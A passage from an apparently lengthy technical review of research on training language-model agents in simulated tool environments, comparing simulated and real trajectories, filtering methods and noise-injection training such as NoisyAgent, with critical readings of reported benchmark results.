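Li and colleagues also compared Simia's trajectories with equal numbers of real ones. Qwen2.5-7B did better on *τ²-Bench* when fine-tuned on 5,000 simulated airline and retail conversations than on 5,000 real ones. The two kinds of data produced agents that did about equally well on OfficeBench, which tests work across programs such as Word, Excel and email, and on three parts of AgentBench that cover shopping, web browsing and operating-system commands.

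When trained on all the simulated data, the same model averaged 40.1% on *τ²-Bench*, compared with 30.4% when trained on the real conversations. The averages were 42.6% and 25.9% on OfficeBench, and 41.6% and 36.4% on AgentBench. For OfficeBench, the model trained on 30,000 simulated trajectories but only 76 real ones, so the gap may mostly show the benefit of more data. The equal-size result on OfficeBench is also weak evidence, because it can't have used more than 76 trajectories of each kind.

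The quality of simulated data can depend heavily on which model writes it. Training on 15,000 simulated conversations written by GPT-5 gave an average score of 35.1% on *τ²-Bench*, while training on 15,000 written by o4-mini gave 24.4%. The o4-mini conversations did no better than a third as many real ones, and probably worse. The gap between the two models could come from GPT-5 making better decisions as the agent or writing more accurate tool replies. On OfficeBench, where o4-mini had also produced the real trajectories, it made almost no difference which model wrote the simulated data.

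The prompt for writing the OfficeBench data introduced another difference. Each real trajectory came from a single-app task, while the prompt asked for tasks that combined several apps, as the test does. The prompt also listed common errors and required the agent to check which files exist before using them. An agent could learn to check for files from a trajectory in which every file name is invented. Li and colleagues did not measure how much of their simulated content was false. They acknowledge that the data can be only as correct as the model that writes it, and that simulation may introduce "distributional bias".

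*From Word to World* (2025) compares real and simulated trajectories collected by the same agent, so differences between teachers can't explain the result. The agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with RL, collected 1,000 successful trajectories in the real environment and 1,000 in a simulator. Fine-tuning on either set worked equally well, according to the survey of text simulators by Li and colleagues. The simulator determined which simulated attempts counted as successes, so some may have been failures, which makes the equal result more impressive.

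But imitating a competent agent is an easy test for a simulator. This agent had probably learned the tasks before it was used with the simulator. Because observations were masked, a false reply from the simulator matters mainly if it leads the agent to take a poor action or lets a failed attempt into the training data.

The survey reports a similar match for WebSynthesis on a subset of WebArena. WebSynthesis searches through possible actions on simulated websites and keeps both successful routes and recoveries from mistakes. An agent may therefore learn something from these trajectories that it would not learn from an equal number of ordinary real ones.

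### Simia's reinforcement learning result

RL depends more on the simulator, because its replies and verdicts determine which behaviour training encourages. Li and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on simulated office trajectories and gave it 64 steps of RL on single-app tasks. One copy trained in the real OfficeBench environment and another in a simulation by o4-mini. They then tested both on tasks with two or three apps:

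| Training | Two-app tasks | Three-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| SFT, then RL in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| SFT, then RL in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The results from the two environments differ by only a few tasks. The paper's percentages fit a test with 51 two-app and 55 three-app tasks, which would mean 33 successes against 31 on two-app tasks and 19 against about 16 on three-app tasks. If we treat the results as independent, a single run on 106 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more. The simulator-trained agent stayed ahead on three-app tasks throughout training, but its successive checkpoints are not independent evidence. The safest reading is that training in the simulator worked about as well as training in the real environment.

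This simulator could also base its replies on the task's actual data. The paper's abstract describes simulation "without access to actual testbed data", but the OfficeBench prompt includes a section headed "Testbed Data of the task". In addition, o4-mini judged success from the transcript, so the rewards, as well as the replies, may have differed from those in the real environment.

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator helped by giving clearer error messages. In their example, the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message, while the simulator's message identifies a conflict with a lunch break. The agent then adjusts its plan and earns the reward. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't evidence that false content helped, because the lunch break may have been in the task's data and real software can also give clear error messages.

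Li and colleagues did not compare real and simulated RL on *τ²-Bench*, because the real version of that benchmark also needs a simulated customer. RL in the simulator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the benchmark from 40.1% to 42.8%, and Qwen3-8B's from 49.3% to 51.0%. Li and colleagues did not measure the simulator's error rate in either setting.

### DreamGym against 80,000 real steps

Chen and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They trained three models with two RL algorithms: GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method on which GRPO is based. For each combination, one agent trained on 80,000 steps in the real environment and another trained only in DreamGym. A third trained in DreamGym and then on 5,000 real steps. The table gives the average success rate over the six combinations, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

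| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% (59.9–68.1) | 62.5% (58.1–68.3) | 70.2% (63.9–75.0) |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% (47.0–81.1) | 63.9% (40.5–72.7) | 70.9% (49.1–82.4) |
| WebArena | 6.4% (4.8–7.3) | 11.8% (9.1–14.5) | 12.2% (9.7–13.9) |

Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym as performing on par with real training on WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop, where the DreamGym agent scored higher in two of the six comparisons and the average gap was under two points. On ALFWorld, it scored lower in all six, by 2.1 to 8.8 points. Imitating 20,000 real steps gave 61.7%, 68.0% and 71.8% on ALFWorld for the three models, while GRPO in DreamGym gave 62.1%, 66.3% and 71.0%. Training in the simulator therefore added little on ALFWorld beyond what imitating real demonstrations achieved, but it did far better than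 imitation on WebShop.

On WebArena, agents trained with DreamGym beat agents trained in the real environment in every comparison, but the real environment had the technical faults described earlier. Of the 165 test tasks, the agents trained in the real environment solved 8 to 12 and the DreamGym agents solved 15 to 24. Chen and colleagues write that DreamGym's success rates exceeded 30% with every model, but the highest figure in their table is 14.5%. They may have meant the relative improvement over real RL, which was more than 30% in all six comparisons.

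The table's figure of zero real data for DreamGym counts only the steps taken during the agent's own RL. Its simulator learned from 3,600 real trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. Chen and colleagues give about ten steps per trajectory as typical, which makes roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps for each environment. Some of the WebArena trajectories came from the best agents on the public leaderboard. A fairer comparison would let the real-environment agents learn from the same trajectories before RL.

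Only DreamGym's agents received newly generated tasks. Without them, DreamGym's agent scored 57.3% on WebShop, while the corresponding agent trained in the real environment scored 65.0%. The simulator alone therefore seems to have been clearly worse than the real environment, and DreamGym's full result seems to reflect both poorer replies from the simulator and better-chosen tasks. Chen and colleagues did not measure what share of the replies was false.

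The third group of agents did best overall, beating RL on 80,000 real steps in 15 of 18 comparisons. On ALFWorld, 5,000 real steps were enough to close the average gap. The real steps may have corrected false rules learned in the simulator or taught the agents things it left out. No agent trained on the 5,000 steps without DreamGym, so we can't tell how much they would have helped alone. The third group's performance is still the study's most useful result for developers. Chen and colleagues estimate that DreamGym needed a third to a fifth of the training effort of real RL on WebArena, so long training in the simulator followed by a short period in the real environment may be a good use of limited resources.

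### Invented apps and unfamiliar tests

Simia and DreamGym trained agents for software that their simulators had seen in examples. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on entirely invented apps would carry over to apps the agent had never seen. Starting with twelve domains, such as finance and travel, one language model invented 65 apps with 1,062 functions, and a second wrote tasks for them. A third, GLM-5.1, played both the teacher agent and the software.

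The simulator had no database, but it could read its earlier replies from the same app. For example, if the agent removed a steak from a shopping basket, the steak should be missing the next time the agent looked. A program checked the format of every reply, and a language model also checked the content of replies to read-only calls. Finally, a stronger model judged each completed trajectory three times, and the team kept the 13,506 that it approved at least twice.

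The team fine-tuned seven Qwen models and tested them on OfficeBench and AppWorld. AppWorld has nine everyday apps that run on real code, and its tasks require 45 calls on average. The results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model show how much difference each part of the data made:

| Training data | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | OfficeBench, two apps | OfficeBench, three apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
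| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 68.6% | 46.4% |
| Simia's office data | 1.6% | 0.7% | 71.6% | 38.0% |
| Simulator without memory | 58.7% | 45.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| Full simulator | 74.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| Full simulator, teacher's reasoning removed | 56.1% | 44.9% | 65.2% | 42.3% |

The full simulator's data helped all seven models on both benchmarks. But none of the agents trained on real trajectories, so the study doesn't show whether real data would have done better. Part of the gain comes from imitating a capable teacher, GLM-5.1, which scores 86.5% on AppWorld's normal tasks. When the team used the older GLM-4.7 as the teacher, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% instead of 74.5%, still far above where it started. The team also wrote the trajectories in the output formats that the two benchmarks require, so some of the gain may come from learning the format, especially for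 the smallest models, which could solve almost no AppWorld tasks before training.

The simulator without memory wrote each reply using only the function's description and the current call, so it could not reliably make later replies reflect the agent's earlier actions. Training on its data still produced about two-thirds of the full simulator's gain on AppWorld's normal tasks, which suggests that consistent replies are not essential.

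However, the full simulator gave better results than the memoryless one in all 28 comparisons across models and tests. On two-app office tasks, training on the memoryless simulator's data lowered two models' scores, from 63.2% to 58.4% and from 69.1% to 60.7%. Data from both simulators went through the same filters, which may have left different numbers of trajectories, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of inconsistent replies.

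For this model, the teacher's reasoning mattered even more than the simulator's memory. Removing the reasoning from the training data lowered the score on normal AppWorld tasks by 18.4 points and left the model worse at office tasks than before training. A model trained without reasoning may also stop reasoning when tested, so the lower scores may not be due only to what the data failed to teach.

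Spreading 3,524 trajectories over twelve domains instead of three also raised the combined success rate, from 62.5% to 67.7%. Simia's data came entirely from OfficeBench's apps, which may explain why training on it nearly eliminated the model's ability to do AppWorld tasks. The two benchmarks also require different output formats, so this loss is weak evidence about the effect of false content.

Lee and colleagues estimated how much of their data was wrong. They had a language model check all 26,716 simulated replies in 1,000 of the trajectories that had passed the filters, and it judged 96.0% valid. Among 469 replies that depended on an earlier change, such as the second look at the shopping basket, 88.7% were judged valid.

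An error rate of 4% amounts to about one invalid reply per trajectory. If the errors were independent, only about a third of the trajectories would be free of them. Human reviewers disagreed with the filter on 8 of 100 trajectories that it had accepted. Agents can evidently learn a great deal from data with this many errors. The study doesn't show how much better they would do without the errors, or how many of the errors mattered. The true error rate may be higher, since the judge had no real system to compare the replies with.

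### Inventions that stay consistent

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents only in invented worlds, so their comparison of generated code with GPT-5, described earlier, concerns how consistent the inventions were and how good the verdicts were. The code-backed agents scored higher overall, but the detailed results don't fit the explanation that consistent state changes caused the difference.

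If consistency were the main cause, the code-backed agents should have had their largest advantage in the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, where later calls depend on earlier ones. Instead, the results there were almost equal for two of the three models:

| Model size | Multi-turn, code | Multi-turn, GPT-5 | Single-turn, code | Single-turn, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.0% | 37.8% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
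| 8 billion | 45.0% | 41.9% | 76.4% | 57.9% |
| 14 billion | 51.9% | 52.4% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The single-turn figures are simple averages of the benchmark's two single-turn categories. Perhaps training with code mainly made agents better at choosing and formatting individual calls. The other benchmarks provide limited evidence that training with code is better. On *τ²-Bench*, the 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GPT-5 scored lower overall but higher on telecom tasks, 29.2% against 23.5%. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of real tool servers, the reported percentages are consistent with a total of 179 tasks, in which case the smallest code-backed agent led by a single task.

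Training details unrelated to the environment's replies changed scores by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues normally trained their agents with only the last few turns of history, to match how the agents would be used. When they trained and tested the smallest agent with the full history instead, its BFCLv3 score fell from 64.5% to 55.4%, nearly the same as the 55.5% scored by the agent trained with GPT-5.

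Running environments on code doesn't guarantee good training either. On BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe, agents trained in EnvScaler, the set of 191 code-backed environments, scored lower than those trained with GPT-5, but they scored higher on *τ²-Bench*. EnvScaler also differed in its tasks and training method. Wang and colleagues measured bugs in both sets of generated code but not how often GPT-5 gave a wrong reply, so their results don't show how error rate affects performance.

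A fictional world can also be free of model errors. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules, with no language model, to create people, family ties, friendships and short articles about them. An agent must search the articles to answer questions such as who is "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". Every statement is consistent with the fictional world, and a program works out the correct answers, so every reward is based on a verified answer.

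The team trained four models by RL on about 55,000 of these questions, and trained the same models on an equal number of questions about real Wikipedia articles from 2018. They used the same search tool and RL method for both, and repeated each training run with two random seeds. The models trained on real articles did better on benchmarks built from the 2018 version of Wikipedia. Their advantage shrank on newer benchmarks for every model, and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

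Kabra and colleagues attribute this to parametric memory, the facts a model can state from its weights without looking them up. An agent that trains on Wikipedia articles can sometimes answer from memory, while one that trains on fictional people has to search. They tested both kinds of agent on two benchmarks, one about real entities and the other a fictional copy. Training on Wikipedia preserved or widened the gap in scores between the benchmarks, while training on fiction closed it. For instance, the larger Qwen model scored 23.6% on the real version and 15.6% on the copy before training. After training on fiction, it scored 39.1% and 40.6%.

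This is good evidence that content with no connection to the real world can train useful skills, as long as the world is consistent and the rewards are right. We can't infer much from it about inconsistent simulators, such as those that forget a cancelled booking. Even an error-free world can teach bad habits. When the questions included rare details about a person, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because those details were enough to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

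## Whether more accurate simulation and filtering produce better agents

If errors in simulated worlds harm agents, then agents should improve when developers make the simulator more accurate or discard trajectories that contain errors. Liu and colleagues found that even the best models get most complicated state changes wrong, so simulators could become much more accurate. In most published tests, the agents do improve. However, making a simulator more accurate often makes its replies more informative too, and filters that remove errors often also remove overly easy tasks, so the results rarely show how much the errors themselves affected the agents.

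### What DreamGym's simulator needs

Chen and colleagues trained agents on versions of DreamGym that each had one part removed. Removing the simulator's step-by-step reasoning caused the large drop in success described earlier, which on WebArena amounts to about ten of the 165 test tasks. The drop may be due as much to less informative replies as to false ones.

When the simulator could no longer look up similar steps from earlier episodes, the agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. The look-up helps most when a page depends on particular facts, such as which products a shop sells. The store of earlier episodes starts with real trajectories, but simulated ones are added during training, so the simulator can later retrieve one of its own mistakes as an example to follow.

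In another version, the simulator wasn't given the earlier turns of the episode. GPT-4o rated the simulator's replies much less consistent because they often drifted off topic. This version is the most relevant to the dispute because its replies are the most likely to contradict one another, but the paper reports no results for agents trained with it.

Agents also did better when the simulator had learned from more real data. On WebShop, their success rate passed 50% once the simulator had learned from 10,000 real steps. With a smaller simulator of 3 billion parameters, the success rate kept rising as the simulator received more data, and reached about 55% at 20,000 steps. We would expect this if accuracy matters, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure each simulator's accuracy.

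*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) describes a similar simulator for websites and phone apps. Agents improved significantly even when the simulator had no information about the test environment. When it could retrieve a limited amount of real experience from that environment, an 8-billion-parameter agent performed about as well as Gemini-Pro on WebArena and GPT-4o on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Retrieval can reduce errors, but it also lets the agent practise on pages that resemble the test.

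### Specialised and general simulators

*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides a more direct comparison, because two different models simulated the environment for the same agent. The team started with a small number of real trajectories from OpenClaw, an open-source platform where agents handle jobs such as scheduling, email and file management. From each trajectory they extracted the user's request and the starting state, including the installed applications and files. They then varied both to make 4,000 simulated tasks, each with its own scoring rubric. Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by RL, with either the general-purpose Qwen3.6-Plus or their own specialised model as the simulator:

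| Training | Simulator's score on AgentWorldBench | Agent's score on Claw-Eval | Agent's score on QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| RL with the general simulator | 50.8 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| RL with the specialised simulator | 58.7 | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent barely improved with the weaker simulator and clearly improved with the stronger one. This is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters, but the two models differ in more than accuracy. AgentWorldBench also doesn't cover OpenClaw, so its scores don't measure how often either simulator was wrong on these tasks. Training an agent with GPT-5.4 as the simulator would help show whether accuracy explains the gain, because GPT-5.4 nearly matched the specialised model on AgentWorldBench without any special training as a simulator.

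In a second experiment, the specialised simulator improved the agent's scores on both benchmarks only when it also received detailed instructions for each task. The team trained the agent on tasks involving external services and tested it on Tool Decathlon and MCPMark. Training in the simulator without these instructions lowered the Tool Decathlon score from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised the MCPMark score from 21.5 to 24.6. With the instructions, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. The team argues that the simulator otherwise lacked the grounding to reply faithfully.

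The better-performing set-up gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions. But the simulator's instructions also included injecting errors and holding back partial results, which made the tasks harder. The agent may have gained as much from the extra difficulty as from more faithful replies.

In one web search study, an agent trained with an unfaithful simulator did better than one trained with a live search engine. The researchers built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows, and told the simulator never to reveal a full answer in its search snippets. They tested the agents on WideSearch, where an agent fills in tables with information from the real web. The agent trained with the simulator raised its score for correct table entries from 34.0% to 50.3%, while the one trained with live search reached 45.6%.

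The agent trained on fiction went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to opening 4.0. The agent trained on real search results dropped to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information to answer the training questions. A simulator that copied the live engine more accurately might therefore have produced a worse agent. The fictional worlds were still internally consistent, so this result is not evidence that random mistakes would help.

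### A memory of past replies

Inconsistent replies cause a particular problem in RL. Suppose an agent has to find out why an online checkout is failing, and the simulated log shows an out-of-memory error in one attempt and a database timeout in the next. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so one attempt may get a higher reward because its log was easier to understand, even if the agent acted no better.

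*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* keeps simulated replies consistent by storing a list of tool calls and replies for each task. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator checks the list for an equivalent call and repeats the reply. If there isn't one, it makes up a reply and adds it to the list. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each can produce at most 160 entries, but the average list had about 30 after training, so it fits easily into the simulator's prompt.

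This memory can cause a different inconsistency because it matches calls by the tool's name and inputs, but the right answer may change during an episode. If an agent looks up a booking, cancels it and looks it up again, the two identical look-ups should return different results. Reusing the first answer would keep attempts consistent with one another but make the episode contradict itself.

The paper states that the memory "significantly improves training stability", but no agent was trained without it, so its effect is unknown. The evidence is better for letting a simulator read its earlier replies from the same episode, as Lee and colleagues did.

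*Mock Worlds* trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 invented tasks and found no improvement from using a simulator with 235 billion parameters instead of 30 billion. This seems to conflict with the OpenClaw result. A likely explanation is that the tools in *Mock Worlds* don't exist, so a simulator can't misrepresent them as long as it follows their descriptions and gives plausible answers. OpenClaw tasks involve files, email and browsers, whose real behaviour a simulator can easily get wrong.

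The vague requests in *Mock Worlds* mattered much more, because they force the agent to ask the user for missing details. When the requests included those details, the trained agent's success on *τ²-Bench* fell from 34.5% to 22.0% on airline tasks and from 57.2% to 35.3% on retail tasks. An agent trained only on mathematics and search problems scored about the same, at 22.0% and 38.2%.

### Real files in a simulated history

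Another way to reduce errors is to let a model invent the trajectory and then replace parts of it with real content. Zeng and colleagues, at ByteDance and several universities, did this for about 300,000 software projects on GitHub. They first extracted each project's list of files, the links between them, and the classes and functions in each file. They then gave a language model this information and the finished code, and it wrote a history of how the project might have been built. In the history, a main agent plans the project and assigns each file to a sub-agent, which reads the files that the assigned file depends on before writing it.

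No program ran during this process. The researchers replaced the results of simulated reads with real files, and the code in each simulated write with the real code. They also made a version with refined reasoning. A model proposed two alternatives to each step of the agent's reasoning, and the researchers kept an alternative if it made the real code easier to predict. They repeated this for three rounds.

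Training masked the observations, so replacing the reads changed only what the trained model saw, while replacing the writes changed what it learned to produce. The agent's thoughts remained invented, and the model learned to produce those too. They were also written with hindsight, because the prompt for the model that wrote them included the finished code and instructions to mention names from it while pretending that the agent had never seen it. A model trained on such thoughts could learn to state details before it has any way of knowing them. The refinement step may make this worse, because quoting parts of the code in advance makes it easier to predict.

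Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens of text and code. In each version, 12% of the tokens came from either the raw code or the invented histories, and the rest of the mixture was the same:

| Test | Raw code | Histories | Histories with refined reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
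| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 66.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Ruler (finding information), 64,000 tokens | 61.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
| APTBench (skills used by agents) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

Models trained on the histories usually did slightly better than those trained on raw code. On HumanEval, the best version solved four more of the 164 problems than the raw-code version. On Ruler, the unrefined version scored 2.9 points lower than the raw-code version at 64,000 tokens, although the paper describes both kinds of history as better at every length. Both history versions also did worse on open-ended research planning, one part of APTBench, where the raw-code version scored 16.1, the unrefined version 13.4 and the refined version 10.4.

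Repetition may explain some of the advantage. At the average length the paper gives, the raw code comes to about 1.5 billion tokens, but its share of the training was 2.4 billion, so the model would have trained on much of the code more than once. The refined histories were about two and a half times as long, so they didn't need to be repeated.

These results show only that grounded histories can be somewhat more useful than raw code, because there is no ungrounded version to compare against. APTBench also tests a model's potential before agent training, so none of these results come from an agent working with real tools.

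### Does pretraining tolerate more noise?

Zeng and colleagues chose continued pretraining, which means further training on a large mixture of text, because they consider it "inherently more robust" to hallucinations than SFT. They reason that pretraining data are usually larger and more diverse. This is plausible for random errors, because only 12% of the tokens in their experiment came from the histories and the rest could dilute occasional mistakes.

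Dilution with ordinary text gives less protection against errors that are consistent across histories. For example, every history might show an agent naming a function before reading the file that defines it, and ordinary text contains few examples of agents reading the file first. The training also masks observations and trains the model on thoughts and actions, which is the similarity to SFT that matters most here.

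The claim that noise does less harm in pretraining than in SFT remains untested, because the researchers didn't use the same histories for SFT. A proper test would train models on grounded and ungrounded histories with both methods. If the claim is right, removing the grounding should do less damage in pretraining.

### An early test of filtering

Filtering discards a simulator's worst output without changing the simulator. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ToolBench, which uses real tools, and ToolAlpaca, which uses simulated ones. ChatGPT had largely written both datasets. The researchers checked whether each request was specific, coherent and possible to fulfil, and whether the tool calls had the right inputs, did everything the user asked and included no unnecessary steps.

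An automated version of these checks found at least one error in 84.0% of ToolBench examples and 44.8% of ToolAlpaca examples. In one erroneous example, the user asks for the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded tool call looks up San Francisco. SFT on this example would train the agent to make up the missing city.

The researchers also measured how useful each example was as a demonstration, by showing it to the model they planned to train and having the model solve seven other requests. They then fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on different selections and measured how many test requests each completed:

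| Training examples | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 35% | 48% |
| Good requests | 49% | 52% |
| Good requests and tool calls | 52% | 54% |
| Good requests and tool calls, useful as demonstrations | 54% | 55% |
| Full dataset | 45% | 56% |

The selections contained 10,000 of ToolBench's 73,000 examples and 2,000 of ToolAlpaca's 4,200. Training on the best selection gave better results than training on the full dataset for ToolBench, but only equal results for ToolAlpaca. The ToolAlpaca test had 100 requests, so even the best selection's seven-point lead over the random sample could be chance.

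Most of the ToolBench gain came from choosing good requests. Also checking the tool calls added three points, which is within the margin of error. But bad requests can lead to bad tool calls. If a request leaves out the city, for example, the model may invent one. The researchers had also repaired or discarded test requests that were vague, incoherent or impossible. The filtered training data therefore resembled the test more closely than the random sample did, which may exaggerate the benefit of filtering.

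None of the checks covered false tool replies. The study shows that bad requests and actions can do considerable harm under SFT, but it provides little evidence about invented observations.

### What recent filters remove

More recent experiments also favour filtering, but the filters remove different things. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, generated 1,781 training tasks for government data services. They removed malformed tasks and tasks whose stored answers were out of date. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate after RL from 24.2% to 30.9%. Part of the gain probably came from more accurate rewards, because correct attempts are marked wrong when the stored answer is outdated.

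Kim and colleagues also tested links between tools, in which one tool's output supplies another's input. A language model had proposed the links, and only 50.2% of those tested worked with the live services. Removing links that kept failing raised the figure to 62.7%. Kim and colleagues didn't train an agent on tasks built from the unchecked links, so we don't know how much the filtering improved the agent.

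*Meta-Task* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on command-line tasks. The model scored 3.3 points higher when trained on 3,221 trajectories that had passed both automatic tests and a language-model judge than when trained on 5,004 that had passed only the tests. The judge mainly removed tasks that gave away too much of the answer and trajectories that were too short to teach much. The gain is therefore stronger evidence for filtering out shortcuts and easy tasks than for filtering out hallucinations.

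A trajectory can also reach the right result by poor means. *ClawTrack* (2026) collected about 20,000 trajectories from leading models and scored how well the agent had worked at each stage. Models trained on the 5,000 highest-scoring trajectories did better than models trained on 5,000 chosen at random from those with correct outcomes. Quantity can't explain the difference, but the highest-scoring trajectories may also have come from different tasks or been easier to imitate, and the random sample doesn't control for that.

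*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared filtering trajectories by the agent's behaviour with filtering them by outcome, for agents that learn to fine-tune other models. The behaviour filter gave an overall score of 30.66, and the outcome filter gave 26.13. The outcome filter led to improvements in eight of twelve settings, compared with seven for the behaviour filter, but its agent completed no successful training runs in two of the other four.

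Better instructions can prevent some errors that filters would otherwise have to catch. In the same study, warning the agents about common mistakes raised the share of usable trajectories from 42% to 56%. Cases of an agent using too little training data fell from 22 to 3 in samples of 100.

### When a filter is too strict

Clear cases of an error filter making an agent worse are hard to find. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, favours the strictest of the three selection rules it tried, which keeps only trajectories that beat the original program. But researchers who introduce a filter are more likely to report it when it works, so published results may overstate the benefits of filtering.

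There are still good reasons to expect filtering to have a downside. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that tasks written by Llama-3.1-8B varied less in difficulty after filtering, and interprets this as a sign that the filter removed only poor tasks and preserved the variety of valid ones. But the range would also narrow if the filter discarded some difficult but valid tasks.

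The same paper shows why losing tasks could matter. With only 200 different tasks, collecting more trajectories per task slightly lowered test performance. With 400 it helped a little, and with 800 it helped steadily. Filtering 800 tasks down to 200 could therefore hurt the agent more by reducing variety than it helps by removing errors, and extra attempts at the remaining tasks wouldn't make up for the lost variety.

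Kim and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they removed purely sequential tasks, in which each tool call depends on the one before. First-attempt success stayed at about 31%, but the share of test tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts fell from 46.9% to 40.0%. They removed these tasks as an experiment, but an error filter could have a similar effect because it tends to discard longer tasks.

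In RL, the choice of filter can matter more than its strictness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and found that more aggressive filtering "is not universally beneficial". Performance improved when training kept the tasks where rewards varied most between attempts, and got worse when it kept those where rewards varied least. Filtering for high variation selects tasks that allow useful comparisons between attempts, but it doesn't check for errors. A simulator that gave random rewards would also make them vary, so this filter could favour tasks with unreliable rewards.

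Developers can also limit the amount of invented data without discarding individual trajectories. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) did this for agents that learn from fixed datasets and don't use language models. Performance was best with a synthetic trajectory ratio of 30% to 50% and became highly unstable at 100%, which the paper attributes to excessive noise. The best ratio for a language-model agent may be quite different, since it would depend on the simulator's accuracy and the variety in the real data.

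## Training with deliberately wrong tool results

The most direct way to test whether errors help an agent is to add them on purpose. Researchers take a working environment, corrupt some of the tools' replies, and compare agents trained with and without corruption. They know which replies are wrong and can still judge success by the original task. Agents trained with corrupted replies usually cope better with unreliable tools, and some also do slightly better when the tools work. But many of the errors in these experiments are easy to notice, such as a timeout or a reply that stops halfway. Training has so far done much less to protect agents from false replies that look plausible.

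### How NoisyAgent adds errors

*Learning to Act under Noise* describes NoisyAgent, a training method for tasks such as customer service, food delivery and travel booking. During training, a language model alters some tool replies by replacing them with an error message, cutting them short, inserting false or inconsistent information, or padding them with irrelevant detail. Some of the simulated customers also become vague, change their minds or ramble.

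The goal of the task stays the same. If a customer wants to return a keyboard, the agent succeeds only by returning the keyboard. The corruption makes the tool's reply wrong but leaves the stored state correct, roughly the reverse of a silent state error. Because only some replies are corrupted, the agent can often call the tool again and get the true record.

The agent attempts each task many times, and only some of the attempts contain noise. NoisyAgent calculates advantages separately for the clean and noisy attempts, using each group's own mean and standard deviation.

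Suppose 24 of 32 clean attempts succeed, but only 8 of 32 noisy ones do. If we pooled all 64, every success would have an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The 24 noisy failures would outweigh the 8 noisy successes, and training would discourage much of what the agent did in noisy attempts, including sensible responses to a broken tool. With separate groups, training compares each noisy attempt only with other noisy attempts. A noisy success then has an advantage of +1.73 and a noisy failure −0.58, so the 8 successes carry as much total weight as the 24 failures.

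Training begins without noise. The method tracks the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts (0.50 in this example). When the gap falls below 0.05, the method makes the noise more frequent and more severe, and adds it to a larger share of the attempts, up to half.

### Results with and without noise

The researchers tested the agents on AgentNoiseBench, which adds noise to two existing benchmarks, and on the original versions of both. The table compares NoisyAgent with the same RL algorithm without noise (GSPO, a relative of GRPO), for Qwen3-32B:

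| Domain | Noisy test, trained without noise | Noisy test, NoisyAgent | Clean test, trained without noise | Clean test, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 37.7% | 43.2% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Airline | 39.0% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Telecom | 39.3% | 43.4% | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| Food delivery | 23.8% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| In-store services | 17.5% | 22.0% | 30.5% | 32.3% |
| Travel | 7.5% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% |

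The average gain was 4.7 points in tests with noise and 1.8 points in tests without it. The noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, somewhat favours NoisyAgent because some of the same people built both around the same two sources of noise, users and tools.

The clean gains matter more for the dispute, because they would show that training with errors can improve an agent even on tasks without them, but they are small. On the airline tasks, three points is 6 of 200 test episodes. NoisyAgent beat GSPO in all twelve clean comparisons across two model sizes, but the four repetitions appear to be repeated tests of the same trained agents, so a lucky training run could have raised several scores at once. The paper's appendix also lists tasks from both clean benchmarks as training data. All the agents had this advantage, but it means the scores don't show how they would do on unfamiliar tasks.

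The researchers also removed parts of the method, using Qwen3-8B on food delivery:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| RL without noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| RL with noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| RL with noise of fixed difficulty in some attempts | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Full NoisyAgent | 21.5% | 22.3% |

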